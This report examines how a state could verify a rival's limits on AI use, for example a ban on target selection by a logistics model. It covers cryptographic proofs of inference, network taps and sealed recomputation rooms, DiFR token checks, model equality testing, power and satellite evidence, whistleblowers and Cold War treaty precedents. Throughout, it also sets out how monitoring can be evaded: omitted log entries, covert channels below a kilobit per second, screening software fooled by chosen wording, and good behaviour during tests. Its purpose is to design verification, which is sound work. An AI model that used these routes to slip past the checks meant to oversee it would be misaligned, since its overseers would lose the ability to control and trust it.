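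Sable covers whole replies, including the point where they stop, but each proof reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which the logistics model would reach in four days at 5,000 requests a day. He intends the current version for models whose weights are already public.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster method that gives weaker assurance. The operator commits to all the intermediate values of a computation and then opens a randomly chosen path through the network. This takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. However, it checks only a sample of the computation, and each opening includes the weights along the path. A commercial customer might accept this, but a military operator probably would not.

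So far these proofs concern which model produced a reply. In principle they could also cover a rule about use. Let W be the weights, x the request, y the reply, F the model, and C a filter that both states have agreed on. The operator would prove that it knows W, x and y such that

H(W) = the declared hash, F(W, x) = y, and C(x, y) = "permitted"

and that the hash of x and y appears in the day's published log. The neighbour would learn that the filter had passed the exchange without reading it or trusting any chip. FlashProve and Sable don't do this, since whoever checks their proofs needs to see the request and the reply. The operator would also have to prove the filter's own computation, which would add to the cost, and the filter would make the same mistakes as one in a trusted execution environment.

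The operator also decides which requests to prove. An attested meter counts everything that passes through its machine, but the operator can leave a targeting request out of the log without affecting the other proofs. To notice the omission, the neighbour would need independent evidence of how much work the chips did, which network taps and recomputation are meant to provide.

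## Can computing work be checked while models and data stay secret?

If the neighbour is allowed to install sealed equipment on the base, that equipment can record all the logistics model's inputs and outputs without revealing their meaning to the neighbour.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how computing work could be checked while models and data stay secret. Naci Cankaya, who also led the work on fingerprinting data-centre traffic, published the plan in 2026 as a working draft and asked engineers and security specialists to find its mistakes.

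### One answer, from the server to the verdict

Suppose a supply officer asks an AI model how much diesel a brigade will need on Thursday. The answer leaves the servers as light pulses in a glass fibre. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two fibres fused together, sends one copy to the officer and another to the neighbour's network tap, a device that copies traffic for monitoring. The splitter has no electronics to rig, and either side can examine it under a microscope.

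The tap divides the traffic into portions, hashes each one and sends only the hashes to the neighbour. The tap can't detect where one answer ends and the next begins. Cankaya wants to build it without software, so that there is very little to hack. The operator watches the tap's output through a second splitter and compares it with hashes of its own record of the traffic.

The hashes then pass through a relay that the operator controls. The relay receives the light signal and emits a fresh one, to remove any message hidden in the timing or the light itself. The neighbour watches the relay's output through another splitter to check that the operator hasn't altered the hashes.

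The operator keeps the original data and writes a list of its work, which Cankaya calls a manifest. In one entry, the operator might state that hashes 5,001 to 5,040 belong to the answer about diesel.

Weeks later the neighbour picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data. The data go to a sealed room on the base and never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The room holds at least three small groups of computers. The operator trusts one, the neighbour trusts another, and the third belongs to a third party. Each group confirms that the data match the hashes, then runs the declared model again on the same request.

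This recomputation needs fast AI chips, which neither side can fully trust. Cankaya therefore uses a much simpler machine to control them. It gives the chips the request but not the recorded answer, so a rigged chip can't pass the check by copying that answer. Screening software then checks whether the exchange obeyed the use restriction.

If the three groups agree, the room releases a short signed verdict and nothing else. If they disagree, it releases nothing and the two governments have to investigate. A missing or altered record counts as a failed check. When the rerun gives a different answer from the record, the cause is less clear, because the operator may have lied, recorded the wrong settings or had a faulty machine.

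The tap records requests that the operator could leave out of a log it wrote itself. If the neighbour hears that the model drew up a list of bridges on the afternoon of 14 March, it can demand the traffic from that afternoon, and the operator can't claim the request never happened. This works only if the request crossed a tapped cable, so the boundary has to run between the servers and the officers. An officer whose terminal was inside the boundary could read a list of targets off the screen without anything passing the tap.

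The neighbour can also screen old records again when better software appears, which could expose cheating that earlier checks missed. This requires the operator to store sensitive records for years.

### Somebody still has to visit

Outsiders have to enter the site under this plan, although they don't read anything. Someone must install the taps and make sure no other cable leads out. Cankaya assumes that cameras, sensors or guards of varied backgrounds would then continuously watch the outer perimeter, the cabling and everyone who enters or leaves. Inspectors would also visit occasionally to examine samples of the optical parts, and might take some to a laboratory.

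A military operator could reasonably object that the guards would learn its staff's routines. The operator could reduce this risk by moving the servers to a separate building far from any headquarters, where the guards would see little besides the servers.

The servers might also send signals that bypass the tap, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping these hidden signals below about a kilobit per second is far more achievable than stopping them altogether. That limit would prevent an operator from smuggling out a newly trained model, which has billions of weights, but it would do much less against target selection. In a country 1,000 kilometres square, about 33 bits can give a position to within ten metres, so ten targets would need only about 330 bits.

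The equipment itself should be cheap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price. Stock exchanges already use similar devices to record trades. Taps on the links between the chips would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the data centre's price. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap on these links could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to record random samples.

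The device that would do the hashing at the edge is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months, but that version would then have to withstand attacks by specialists.

### Why a rerun gives a different answer

AI chips often give different results when they repeat the same computation, which makes it harder to check work by recomputing it. The results differ because the chips round after each addition and the order of the additions varies. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again after rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010.

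Real chips keep more digits, but a large model performs billions of additions for every token. The order of these additions depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen, and the model then builds the rest of its answer on a different word. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, 1,000 runs of one request on the same model produced 80 different answers, although the software was set to pick the highest-scoring token every time.

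*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a check that tolerates these differences. The checker feeds the recorded answer through the trusted copy of the model and works out which token that copy would have chosen at each position. Because the checker follows the recorded answer instead of writing a new one, one early difference can't throw off everything after it. This is also faster, because the model can process all the positions at once.

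Models normally choose tokens partly at random, so the checker has to use the same random numbers as the operator. It gets them from a shared seed, a starting number that determines the whole random sequence. For each possible token i, it calculates

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

Here ℓ_i is the model's score for the token, g_i is the random number, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance matters. The software picks the token with the highest z. The checker then measures how far the recorded token falls short:

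gap = z(checker's choice) − z(recorded token)

If the tokens match, the gap is zero. Suppose the checker scores its preferred token, "Tuesday", at 8.31 and the recorded token, "Monday", at 8.30. The gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the recorded token scored only 3.1, the gap would be 5.21, and rounding could hardly explain it. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs.

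The shared seed leaves very little room to cheat. A simpler check measures only how probable the recorded tokens are under the declared model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that check by running a degraded model and adjusting its temperature until the average probability looked right, but the same method didn't defeat DiFR.

### What the experiments found

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, two with about 8 billion parameters and one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about 30 billion. They gave each model 2,000 prompts under nine configurations and collected about a million tokens per configuration. Some configurations represented an honest provider using different chips or software. In others, the researchers deliberately changed something, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but makes the model slightly worse.

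On average, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched between honest runs. The table shows how many tokens the checker needed to separate honest from altered runs when the honest ones came from a mixture of hardware:

| What the researchers changed | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 100 to 500 tokens | A few thousand |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 tokens | A few thousand |
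| Less precise working memory (8-bit) | 1,000 to 5,000 tokens | Detected |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand tokens | Not reliably |
| One token in 100 picked at random from the top two | Detected | Not reliably |

The two failures disappeared when the checker used the same type of chip and the same software as the provider, or when the researchers gave more weight to rare large gaps. They also had to leave one honest set-up out of the main comparison for Qwen3-30B-A3B, because that set-up's rounding differences were about as large as the effect of the 8-bit working memory. A checker that accepted the honest set-up would also have had to accept the 8-bit one.

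A variant of the method needs far less text. The operator also stores a compressed snapshot of the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text, and the checker can then detect 4-bit weights from just two tokens. But the snapshot only shows that the declared model processed the text, not that it wrote it, so a dishonest operator could write any text, run the declared model over it and store a valid snapshot.

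These are good results for a customer who suspects a cloud company of saving money, but a country checking a rival's army would face a harder task. The researchers measured performance at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a country that made 10,000 checks a day would wrongly accuse an honest operator 100 times a day. It would need a stricter threshold, and so more tokens per check.

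Cankaya prefers to make the rerun exact. The operator would record the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how it divides the work between chips and how many requests it processes together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. With this information, software can imitate the original chip's rounding step by step, which Cankaya has demonstrated on a model with 4 billion parameters. His program is slow, but that matters less if the neighbour checks only a small sample.

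With either method, a match shows only that the record is genuine. The screening software has to check whether the request was allowed.

### How many checks are enough?

If a share p of the work is forbidden, and the checker recognises every violation it sees, then n random checks catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 95 per cent confidence, n has to be about 3 divided by p:

| Share of work that is forbidden | Checks needed for 95 per cent | Time at 10,000 checks a day |
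|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 300 days |

The size of the data centre doesn't appear in the formula, so the checks needed are a smaller share of the work at larger sites. At a small site the neighbour could check everything. If the logistics model answers 5,000 requests a day and ten of them concern targets, 300 daily checks have a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one each day, and a 95 per cent chance within five days.

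A commercial service with 10 million requests a day is harder to check. If one request in a million is forbidden, users get ten forbidden answers a day, and about 3,000 before the neighbour has a 95 per cent chance of catching one. Sampling therefore limits how many violations occur, but not how much harm each one does. Cankaya aims to make cheating either very likely to be detected or too small to matter. That makes sense for a ban on training large models, because a violation takes an enormous amount of computing. It makes less sense for a ban on target selection, because one answer may be enough to destroy a bridge.

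The formula also assumes that the checker knows a violation when it sees one. If it recognises only a share r of them, the probability falls to

1 − (1 − p × r)ⁿ

With r at 10 per cent, the neighbour would need about 50 days instead of five to catch the targeting officers. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the misses as random. If the officers find a wording that the software always misses, or spread their project across innocent-looking requests, r is zero and extra checks don't help. Cankaya considers using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. His plan provides a place to run the screening software, but somebody else has to write it.

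False alarms cause a different problem. The hypothetical filter from the discussion of attestation misses 20 per cent of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of permitted ones. With 300 checks a day, it would flag about three permitted requests daily but only one forbidden request every two days, so roughly one flagged request in seven would be a real violation. Someone would then have to find the real violations, though no outsider may read any of the flagged records. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing a little more, that ends with a finding of either malice or technical error. He does not specify what each step would involve.

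### Telling training from inference

An operator might declare that its chips run finished models but never train them. This limit matters in the logistics case because a state could retrain its model on reconnaissance reports. The claim is easier to test than a claim about purpose because training a model loads the chips differently from running one.

During training, the chips repeatedly exchange corrections to the weights, often across the whole cluster. During inference, a group of a few hundred chips or fewer can usually answer requests by itself. A tap on the links between groups would reveal the difference without anyone reading the data. The verifier could also limit the capacity of those links to make large-scale training impractically slow, an idea Scher and Thiergart explored. Some newer training methods exchange corrections much less often, which weakens both approaches.

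A machine's power use can also provide evidence of what it is computing. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a version of the AI model Claude was given measurements of a machine's power use, memory, clock speed, temperature and workload. From these it inferred whether the machine was training or running a model and estimated that model's size. It also reported its confidence and the signals it had relied on. The demonstration makes the approach plausible, but an operator could disguise the pattern by adding pointless calculations, or falsify the measurements if they came from its own sensors.

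Small amounts of hidden work would be hard to detect this way, even if nobody had tampered with the sensors. If the neighbour can use a power meter to estimate the amount of computing to within 10 per cent, ten extra minutes a day, or 0.7 per cent, would fall within the margin of error. Nobody could tell work on convoys from work on targets by power use, because both are inference with the same model.

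### What the checks give away

The neighbour's computers in the sealed room handle the operator's weights and requests directly, so the operator needs to know how much could leak out through the verdicts. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, and less if the answer is predictable. With a share q of failed checks, the average is

bits per verdict = −q × log₂ q − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

If every check passes, the neighbour learns only that the checked work complied. If 1 per cent fail, each verdict reveals about 0.08 bits of information, so 300 checks a day reveal about 24 bits.

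If the neighbour can choose the question, its software could pretend to look for targeting requests while reporting whether a certain brigade was in the northern half of the country. With well-chosen questions, 300 verdicts a day could carry 300 bits, enough to give nine positions to within ten metres. The operator should insist on approving every program before it enters the room. The comparison between the three groups of computers also helps, because the operator's own machines would have to reach the same verdict.

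A rigged computer can still leak information by failing on purpose. If it gives a wrong result, the groups disagree and no verdict comes out, and the neighbour learns one bit from the missing verdict. Cankaya proposes allowing a fixed number of faults, after which the operator may investigate. He warns that even a few bits could matter here, so the room needs much stricter protection than the rest of the data centre. *Agentic Witnessing*, another proposal he discusses, has an AI auditor read private files and reply only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each reply reveals at most two bits.

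Secrets can also travel the other way, from hidden work on the servers to the operator. Cankaya and colleagues estimated in 2026 how much could still leak through the tapped cables, and found that the largest remaining route was the answers. When a check accepts several possible tokens, the choice between them can carry a message, and on a very large cluster these choices add up to a serious leak. Exact reruns would remove most of that freedom. The figures are calculations for a device that nobody has tested yet, so they are more useful for deciding which problem to solve first than for measuring security.

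### Trials on real machines

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. Its account of the pilot describes the equipment but gives no detection rates. The firm is also working on ways to hash network traffic, analyse power use and wipe a machine's memory so that nothing undeclared remains.

*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the start-up Lucid Computing, describes a trial in which a team tries to defeat monitoring equipment. Lucid is fitting the equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute that uses its machines for real work. The team doing the testing is from the institute, and Lucid doesn't see its test plan beforehand. Lucid and the institute agreed before testing began to publish the results even if the equipment failed.

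The first version tests claims about where the chips are, which model they have loaded and whether the work matches a signed list of jobs. The attackers will try to fake attestation reports and power readings, send data out by hidden routes and tamper with the hardware. Lucid wants to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10 per cent, and to detect any unauthorised move of the chips or unusually heavy network traffic. The equipment measures network traffic but does not record its contents, so this version could not tell whether the work concerned fuel or targets. Lucid plans to add recomputation during the 18-month project.

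The project was just starting when Lucid described it, so the promised reports of failures and successes were still to come. For now, the best published evidence on what goes wrong comes from the DiFR experiments, including their two failures on mixed hardware. Lucid also runs a test site in Sunnyvale, California. According to Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, qualified researchers can test power, network and physical checks there for free if they commit to publishing their findings, although Lucid doesn't guarantee them GPUs.

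According to Lucid's summary of Amodo's grades for the field's progress, the mathematical methods had advanced well, but work on securing the recomputation servers, on proving that taps are correctly installed and on physical security was not on track. Nobody had begun testing recomputation against skilled attackers.

Lucid concedes that its sixteen-chip system is far smaller than a frontier cluster and that nobody knows how to extend it to a hundred thousand chips. Scale is less of an obstacle for the logistics model, which runs on 64 chips. A bigger difference is that the institute invited Lucid in and lets it work on the machines, while an army would have reasons to make the installation as difficult as possible.

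## What can outsiders see for themselves?

An operator that refuses both attestation and sealed equipment still has to house its computers, supply them with power and employ people to run them. Rival states can observe some of this from outside with their own satellites, signals intelligence and other "national technical means". During the Cold War these methods sometimes revealed what an installation was for, because negotiators had tied its permitted purpose to features that a camera could record.

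### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In the 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty), the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to defend their whole territory against long-range missiles. Such a defence needs interceptor missiles and large radars to guide them. Because the radars take years to build and the interceptors can follow later, the negotiators paid close attention to radars. But both countries also wanted large radars to warn them of an attack, and a radar built for warning can also help guide interceptors.

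The negotiators separated the two purposes by geography. Each side could build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward. A radar in that position detects an attack early but is badly placed to follow warheads towards targets in the interior.

The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that accompany the treaty also limited other large radars. A radar's "potential", its average power in watts multiplied by the area of its antenna in square metres, could not exceed three million. An antenna of 45 by 37 metres reaches that limit at about 1,800 watts, less than many kettles use, so anyone who could measure the antenna could be confident that the radar was over the limit. However, there was an exception based on a radar's purpose. A country could put radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space" anywhere.

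In July 1983 American analysts found a half-built radar of about that size near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a declassified report, places it about 760 kilometres inside the nearest border. The analysts worked out its age by comparing it with older pictures of similar radars. Its transmitter was as far along as one radar's had been after two years of building and another's after two and a half. Cloud and the long northern nights had delayed the discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

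Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking satellites, but its design suggested otherwise. The antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of Soviet early-warning radars, which watch the sky from the horizon upwards. Soviet satellite-tracking radars combined antennas at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees to cover the whole sky. The new radar also faced north-east across Siberia, where Soviet early-warning coverage had a gap, and its buildings closely resembled those of known early-warning radars.

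No single feature was conclusive, since a radar tilted at 20 degrees can track some satellites, but together they were strong evidence against the Soviet claim that the radar was for tracking satellites. If one genuine satellite tracker in fifty would look like this by chance, and a disguised early-warning radar always would, the likelihood ratio is 0.02. A 50 per cent chance that the claim was true would then fall to about 2 per cent.

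American officials agreed much less about why the Soviet Union had built the radar. Some thought it would direct a nationwide missile defence. According to *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* (Kaplan, 1985), a classified 1984 CIA report concluded that it would not. The radar pointed the wrong way to track American land-based missiles, used a frequency that nuclear explosions disrupt, and had one face, while Soviet missile-defence radars had four. A group of American scientists who later visited the site agreed, because the distance between the antennas suited only early warning. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat* quoted one of them as saying it was "not a threat, although it is a violation". The Americans could establish a breach without settling the radar's purpose, because the treaty prohibited even an early-warning radar in that location facing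 that direction.

Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's central staff, acknowledged that the Krasnoyarsk radar's orientation contradicted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in an internal note of December 1986, since published by George Washington University. In 1987 the Soviet Union let three American congressmen tour the site, where they found an empty shell. That summer it had also tentatively offered to limit the site's electricity supply and accept periodic inspections, to show that the radar could only track satellites. The United States did not respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*.

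On 23 October 1989, Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze told parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty" and that the government would dismantle it. He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders about the radar's purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

The Soviet military chose Krasnoyarsk because it was cheaper than a permitted site, Michael Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), drawing on a book by two former Soviet experts who took part in arms control. The military needed a radar to cover the north-east, but a permitted site such as Norilsk had harsh weather and nothing to support construction. Satellite tracking was a convenient cover story for the radar at Krasnoyarsk.

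Six years passed between the discovery and the admission, but the delay did little military harm because the radar never operated. The physicist Michael Lewis wrote in *Krasnoyarsk radar* (Christian Science Monitor, 1985) that the treaty made this kind of cheating visible long before it mattered. A ban on selecting targets with AI allows no such early warning, because a model can start selecting them the day someone asks it to.

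### Bombers that had to look different

The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), limited heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union also used one of its bomber types as a tanker to refuel other aircraft. If the tankers looked like bombers, American analysts could not count the bombers.

The negotiators settled on "functionally related observable differences", which are visible features that show whether an aircraft can carry out a bomber's mission. An aircraft of a bomber type was exempt from the limit only if such features showed that it could not, and the other side had to be able to check them by national technical means. Permanently closing the bomb bay would presumably have qualified, but a coat of paint would not. The Soviet Union agreed to give 31 tankers such features within six months of the treaty's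 entry into force.

The rule was looser for existing bombers that carried no long-range cruise missiles. They only had to look different from those that did, even if the difference had nothing to do with carrying missiles. The United States later put curved fairings on the wings of its missile-carrying B-52Gs, largely so that Soviet satellites could identify them. Such a mark is only a label, so the verifier has to trust that it is on the right aircraft. The treaty also exempted the Soviet Tu-142, a submarine hunter derived from a bomber, without requiring any alteration.

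Both treaties also banned deliberate concealment from national technical means. SALT II barred covering missile silos or encrypting radio signals from missile tests when this impeded verification. The Soviet Union went on encrypting some of these signals, and the two governments disagreed about how much encryption the treaty allowed. A ban on concealment is useful because the covering itself is a breach, so the verifier doesn't have to prove what is underneath. But neither treaty required a country to change its existing construction practices, so ordinary roofs remained legal.

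The US Senate never ratified SALT II, though both governments said for several years that they would respect its limits. The idea of a functional difference doesn't depend on whether the treaty was ratified.

### What would the AI equivalent be?

An equivalent for AI would be a system that visibly lacks something the forbidden use needs, such as a sensor, a network link, a power supply or a group of staff. How much this shows depends on whether outsiders can confirm that it is missing and how quickly the operator could put it back. The following three examples are invented.

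A city says that its AI system counts traffic and never identifies people. With cameras, the city could do either. If it uses wire loops buried under the road instead, the system can detect a car but can't record a face, whatever instructions anyone gives the model. Residents can check each junction for cameras, and installing them at 400 junctions would take months of work in public view. This is about the best outsiders can do to verify an AI system's limits without inspecting it. But they still can't rule out a different system that uses cameras in shops and stations, which the police might have.

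The army with the logistics model moves its 64 chips to a building without antennas, 50 kilometres from the headquarters and the units that process reconnaissance. Satellites can confirm the distance and the lack of antennas, but not the lack of a buried cable. An officer could also bring in reconnaissance reports on a memory stick, so the army could get around the separation in an afternoon. The absence of intelligence analysts from the building would be even weaker evidence, since they could work from elsewhere.

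The army could also limit the building's power supply, much as the Soviet Union offered to do at Krasnoyarsk. A supply of 120 kilowatts would run 64 chips and their cooling but not the thousands of chips needed to train a very large model. Larger electrical transformers usually stand outdoors and take months to order and install, although diesel generators could arrive within days. The limit would be good evidence against large-scale training but no evidence against selecting targets, which needs very little power.

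Lamberth and Scharre (2023) suggest regulating visible characteristics of weapons, such as size, weight and payload. An article in Lawfare points out that bomb bays and mounting points are visible from outside, but outsiders can't tell by looking whether an armed vehicle attacks under remote control or by itself, since the same vehicle can do both. The article therefore favors a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles. Even that ban would be hard to check for small drones, because a soldier can attach a grenade to one in minutes.

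Functional differences help outsiders verify a limit when the forbidden use needs a physical part that is slow to install. But most forbidden uses of a general-purpose model need only different data, which doesn't change how a building looks.

A ban on concealment would transfer more easily, at least for large sites. States could agree not to bury cooling equipment, hide it under false roofs or send waste heat into a lake to avoid detection. A ban on encryption would not work, because every well-run data centre encrypts its traffic to protect it from theft.

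### Heat, power and paperwork

The table shows what each outside source can establish about an AI system:

| Source | Existence | Scale | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Large sites | Roughly | Hardly anything |
| Electricity use | Large sites | Fairly well | Hardly anything |
| Chip purchases | That chips entered a country | Well, until someone resells them | Nothing |
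| Procurement and hiring records | Often | Roughly | Sometimes, in the operator's own words |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Yes, with the right source | Yes, with the right source | Yes, with the right source |
| Tests through a public interface | Only the public system | No | Only how the public system behaves |

A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. Thermal images can show that the site is in use. Scher and Thiergart note that a data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips run constantly, while the temperature of most commercial buildings changes with working hours. But they doubt that satellites can distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and even a factory may be hard to rule out. Aircraft and drones can photograph a site from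 the side and capture details a few centimetres across, though flying them over a rival's territory requires permission or secrecy.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines hiding a site with 100,000 H100s under the sea. This is technically feasible, but building the site would require a conspicuous operation at sea. Disguising the data centre as an ordinary industrial building is easier, since the equipment arrives in normal lorries and staff can come and go without attracting attention. The disguise may be easier to detect once the site is running, presumably because the site must release its heat.

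Electricity use gives a better estimate of scale, since it sets a rough limit on how much computing a site can do. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares this with economists' use of China's electricity consumption to question its growth figures. The verifier would need data from the rival's grid, probably from spies, and an operator could avoid the grid by putting the computers inside a power station. That would hide both the heat and the power use, so satellite images and electricity data aren't independent evidence.

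Customs and bank records can reveal a sudden rise in chip imports that the declared sites don't explain. The United States already checks on some exported military equipment before and after delivery. Wasil and colleagues list shell companies, older chips and domestic manufacture as ways around such checks. Even complete records wouldn't show what the chips are for, because an army buys the same chips to plan convoys as to select targets.

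Procurement records can be more informative, because a buyer has to tell sellers what it wants. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) examined 343 AI-related contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. They were able to sort the contracts by function, with categories that included logistics and automatic target recognition. If the army with the logistics model advertised for software that finds artillery in aerial photographs, or a base that claimed to do only logistics hired image analysts, its neighbour would have good reason to ask questions. Finding no such advertisement would be only weak evidence that the declaration was true, because armies don't publish their most sensitive orders, and a government that notices foreigners reading its tenders can stop publishing the rest.

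### People who talk

An insider can directly report what a system is for. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

Most of the evidence comes from business. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016, three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of its customers' money a day. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

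In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where the law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The difference suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud, although health care may differ in other ways, and nobody can count the frauds that were never exposed. Of the employee whistleblowers whom the researchers could identify, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

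These results may not carry over to a rival's army. Officers who report a secret military programme to a foreign government risk prison or worse, and no court will protect them. Their numbers also matter. If each person who knows about a violation has a chance q of reporting it in a given year, and N people know, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With q at 1 per cent, the chance that someone reveals the secret is 89 per cent if all 220 users of the logistics model know it, but only 10 per cent if ten officers do. Biopreparat had one senior defector in some fifteen years, which suggests that q can be far below 1 per cent. The formula also holds only if people decide independently, and a careful operator would choose ten officers for their loyalty.

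Wasil and colleagues suggest that the verifier regularly interview staff, because a government could stop staff from contacting the verifier themselves. Interviews are less intrusive than reading the logs, but the operator would still have to allow them and would probably coach its staff first.

A programme that pays for tips also has to sort them. The SEC received about 25,000 in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from just two people, and paid about $255 million to 47 whistleblowers. Some informants also lie, as an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball did when he told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The American secretary of state presented this claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Investigators found no such laboratories after the invasion, and in 2011 the engineer admitted that he had invented them. Verifiers should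 therefore use tips to decide where to look. The most useful tips include a detail that can be confirmed with other evidence, such as a date, a room number or the hash of a file.

Intelligence services can also intercept messages or break into networks, which might reveal an officer passing the model's answers to the artillery. Baker and colleagues warn that such methods are adversarial and that third parties can't easily check the results. A government that publishes an intercepted message also tells its rival which line to stop using, so it may know about a violation for years without being able to prove it to anyone else. Insiders sometimes go to journalists. In 2025, journalists helped expose an Israeli intelligence unit's use of Microsoft's cloud for surveillance.

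### Testing a model from outside

If the public can use a system, anyone can test it by sending it questions. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test of whether companies that sell access to a well-known model really run that model. The method requires a trusted copy of the model for comparison, but it doesn't need the company's help, unlike the checks that use a shared random seed.

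The tester sends the same questions many times to both the trusted copy and the company's service. It then compares the two sets of answers:

difference = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

Suppose the question is "Name a fruit". Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy says "apple" 70 per cent of the time and "pear" 30 per cent, while the service says each half the time. The average similarity is 0.58 within the first set of answers, 0.50 within the second and 0.50 between them. Adding the first two averages and subtracting twice the third gives a difference of 0.08. Two identical models would score zero, apart from chance, so the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and checks how often a shuffle produces a difference at least as large as the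 real one.

With an average of ten answers per question, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across the alterations the researchers tried. They then applied it to 31 commercial services selling access to four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that didn't match Meta's published weights. If the false alarm rate was the customary 5 per cent, chance would explain one or two of these. The rest had changed something, but the test can't show whether they were saving money, had a fault or used different settings.

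Outsiders can also misread a real change. In the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June. But every number in the test was prime, and critics showed that the model had mostly switched from guessing "yes" to guessing "no". Many readers mistook this change in behaviour for a loss of ability.

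A dishonest operator can behave well during tests and not otherwise. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official laboratory test and reduced their emissions while it lasted. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in two of the cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. AI testers can copy this approach by using ordinary accounts and asking ordinary questions.

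Such tests could support a claim about a public service, for instance that a benefits office's chatbot doesn't ask applicants about their religion. They can't show what the office does with the conversations, or whether its staff use another version of the model. The logistics model has no public interface, so its neighbour can't test it this way.

### From hundreds of megawatts to one server

The largest AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city. A server with eight H100s can run a capable model and draws about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric-car charger. A 500-megawatt site therefore uses as much power as 50,000 such servers. The logistics model's 5,000 requests a day, at about 1,000 tokens each, average only about 60 tokens a second, which one server could handle. The ten requests about targets would take that server a few minutes.

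This largely determines what a search that finds nothing is worth. The table assumes that outsiders never report a hidden site where there is none. The chances of detection are invented, and the power figures are rough:

| Size of hidden site | Power | Chance that outsiders find it within a year | Likelihood ratio if they find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 100 megawatts | 95 per cent | 20 |
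| 10,000 chips | 10 megawatts | 60 per cent | 2.5 |
| 64 chips | 80 kilowatts | 2 per cent | 1.02 |
| 8 chips | 10 kilowatts | 0.5 per cent | 1.005 |

If the neighbour starts out thinking a hidden site is as likely as not, a year without a discovery would make it about 95 per cent confident that there is no hidden site with 100,000 chips, but would barely change its estimate for a single hidden server.

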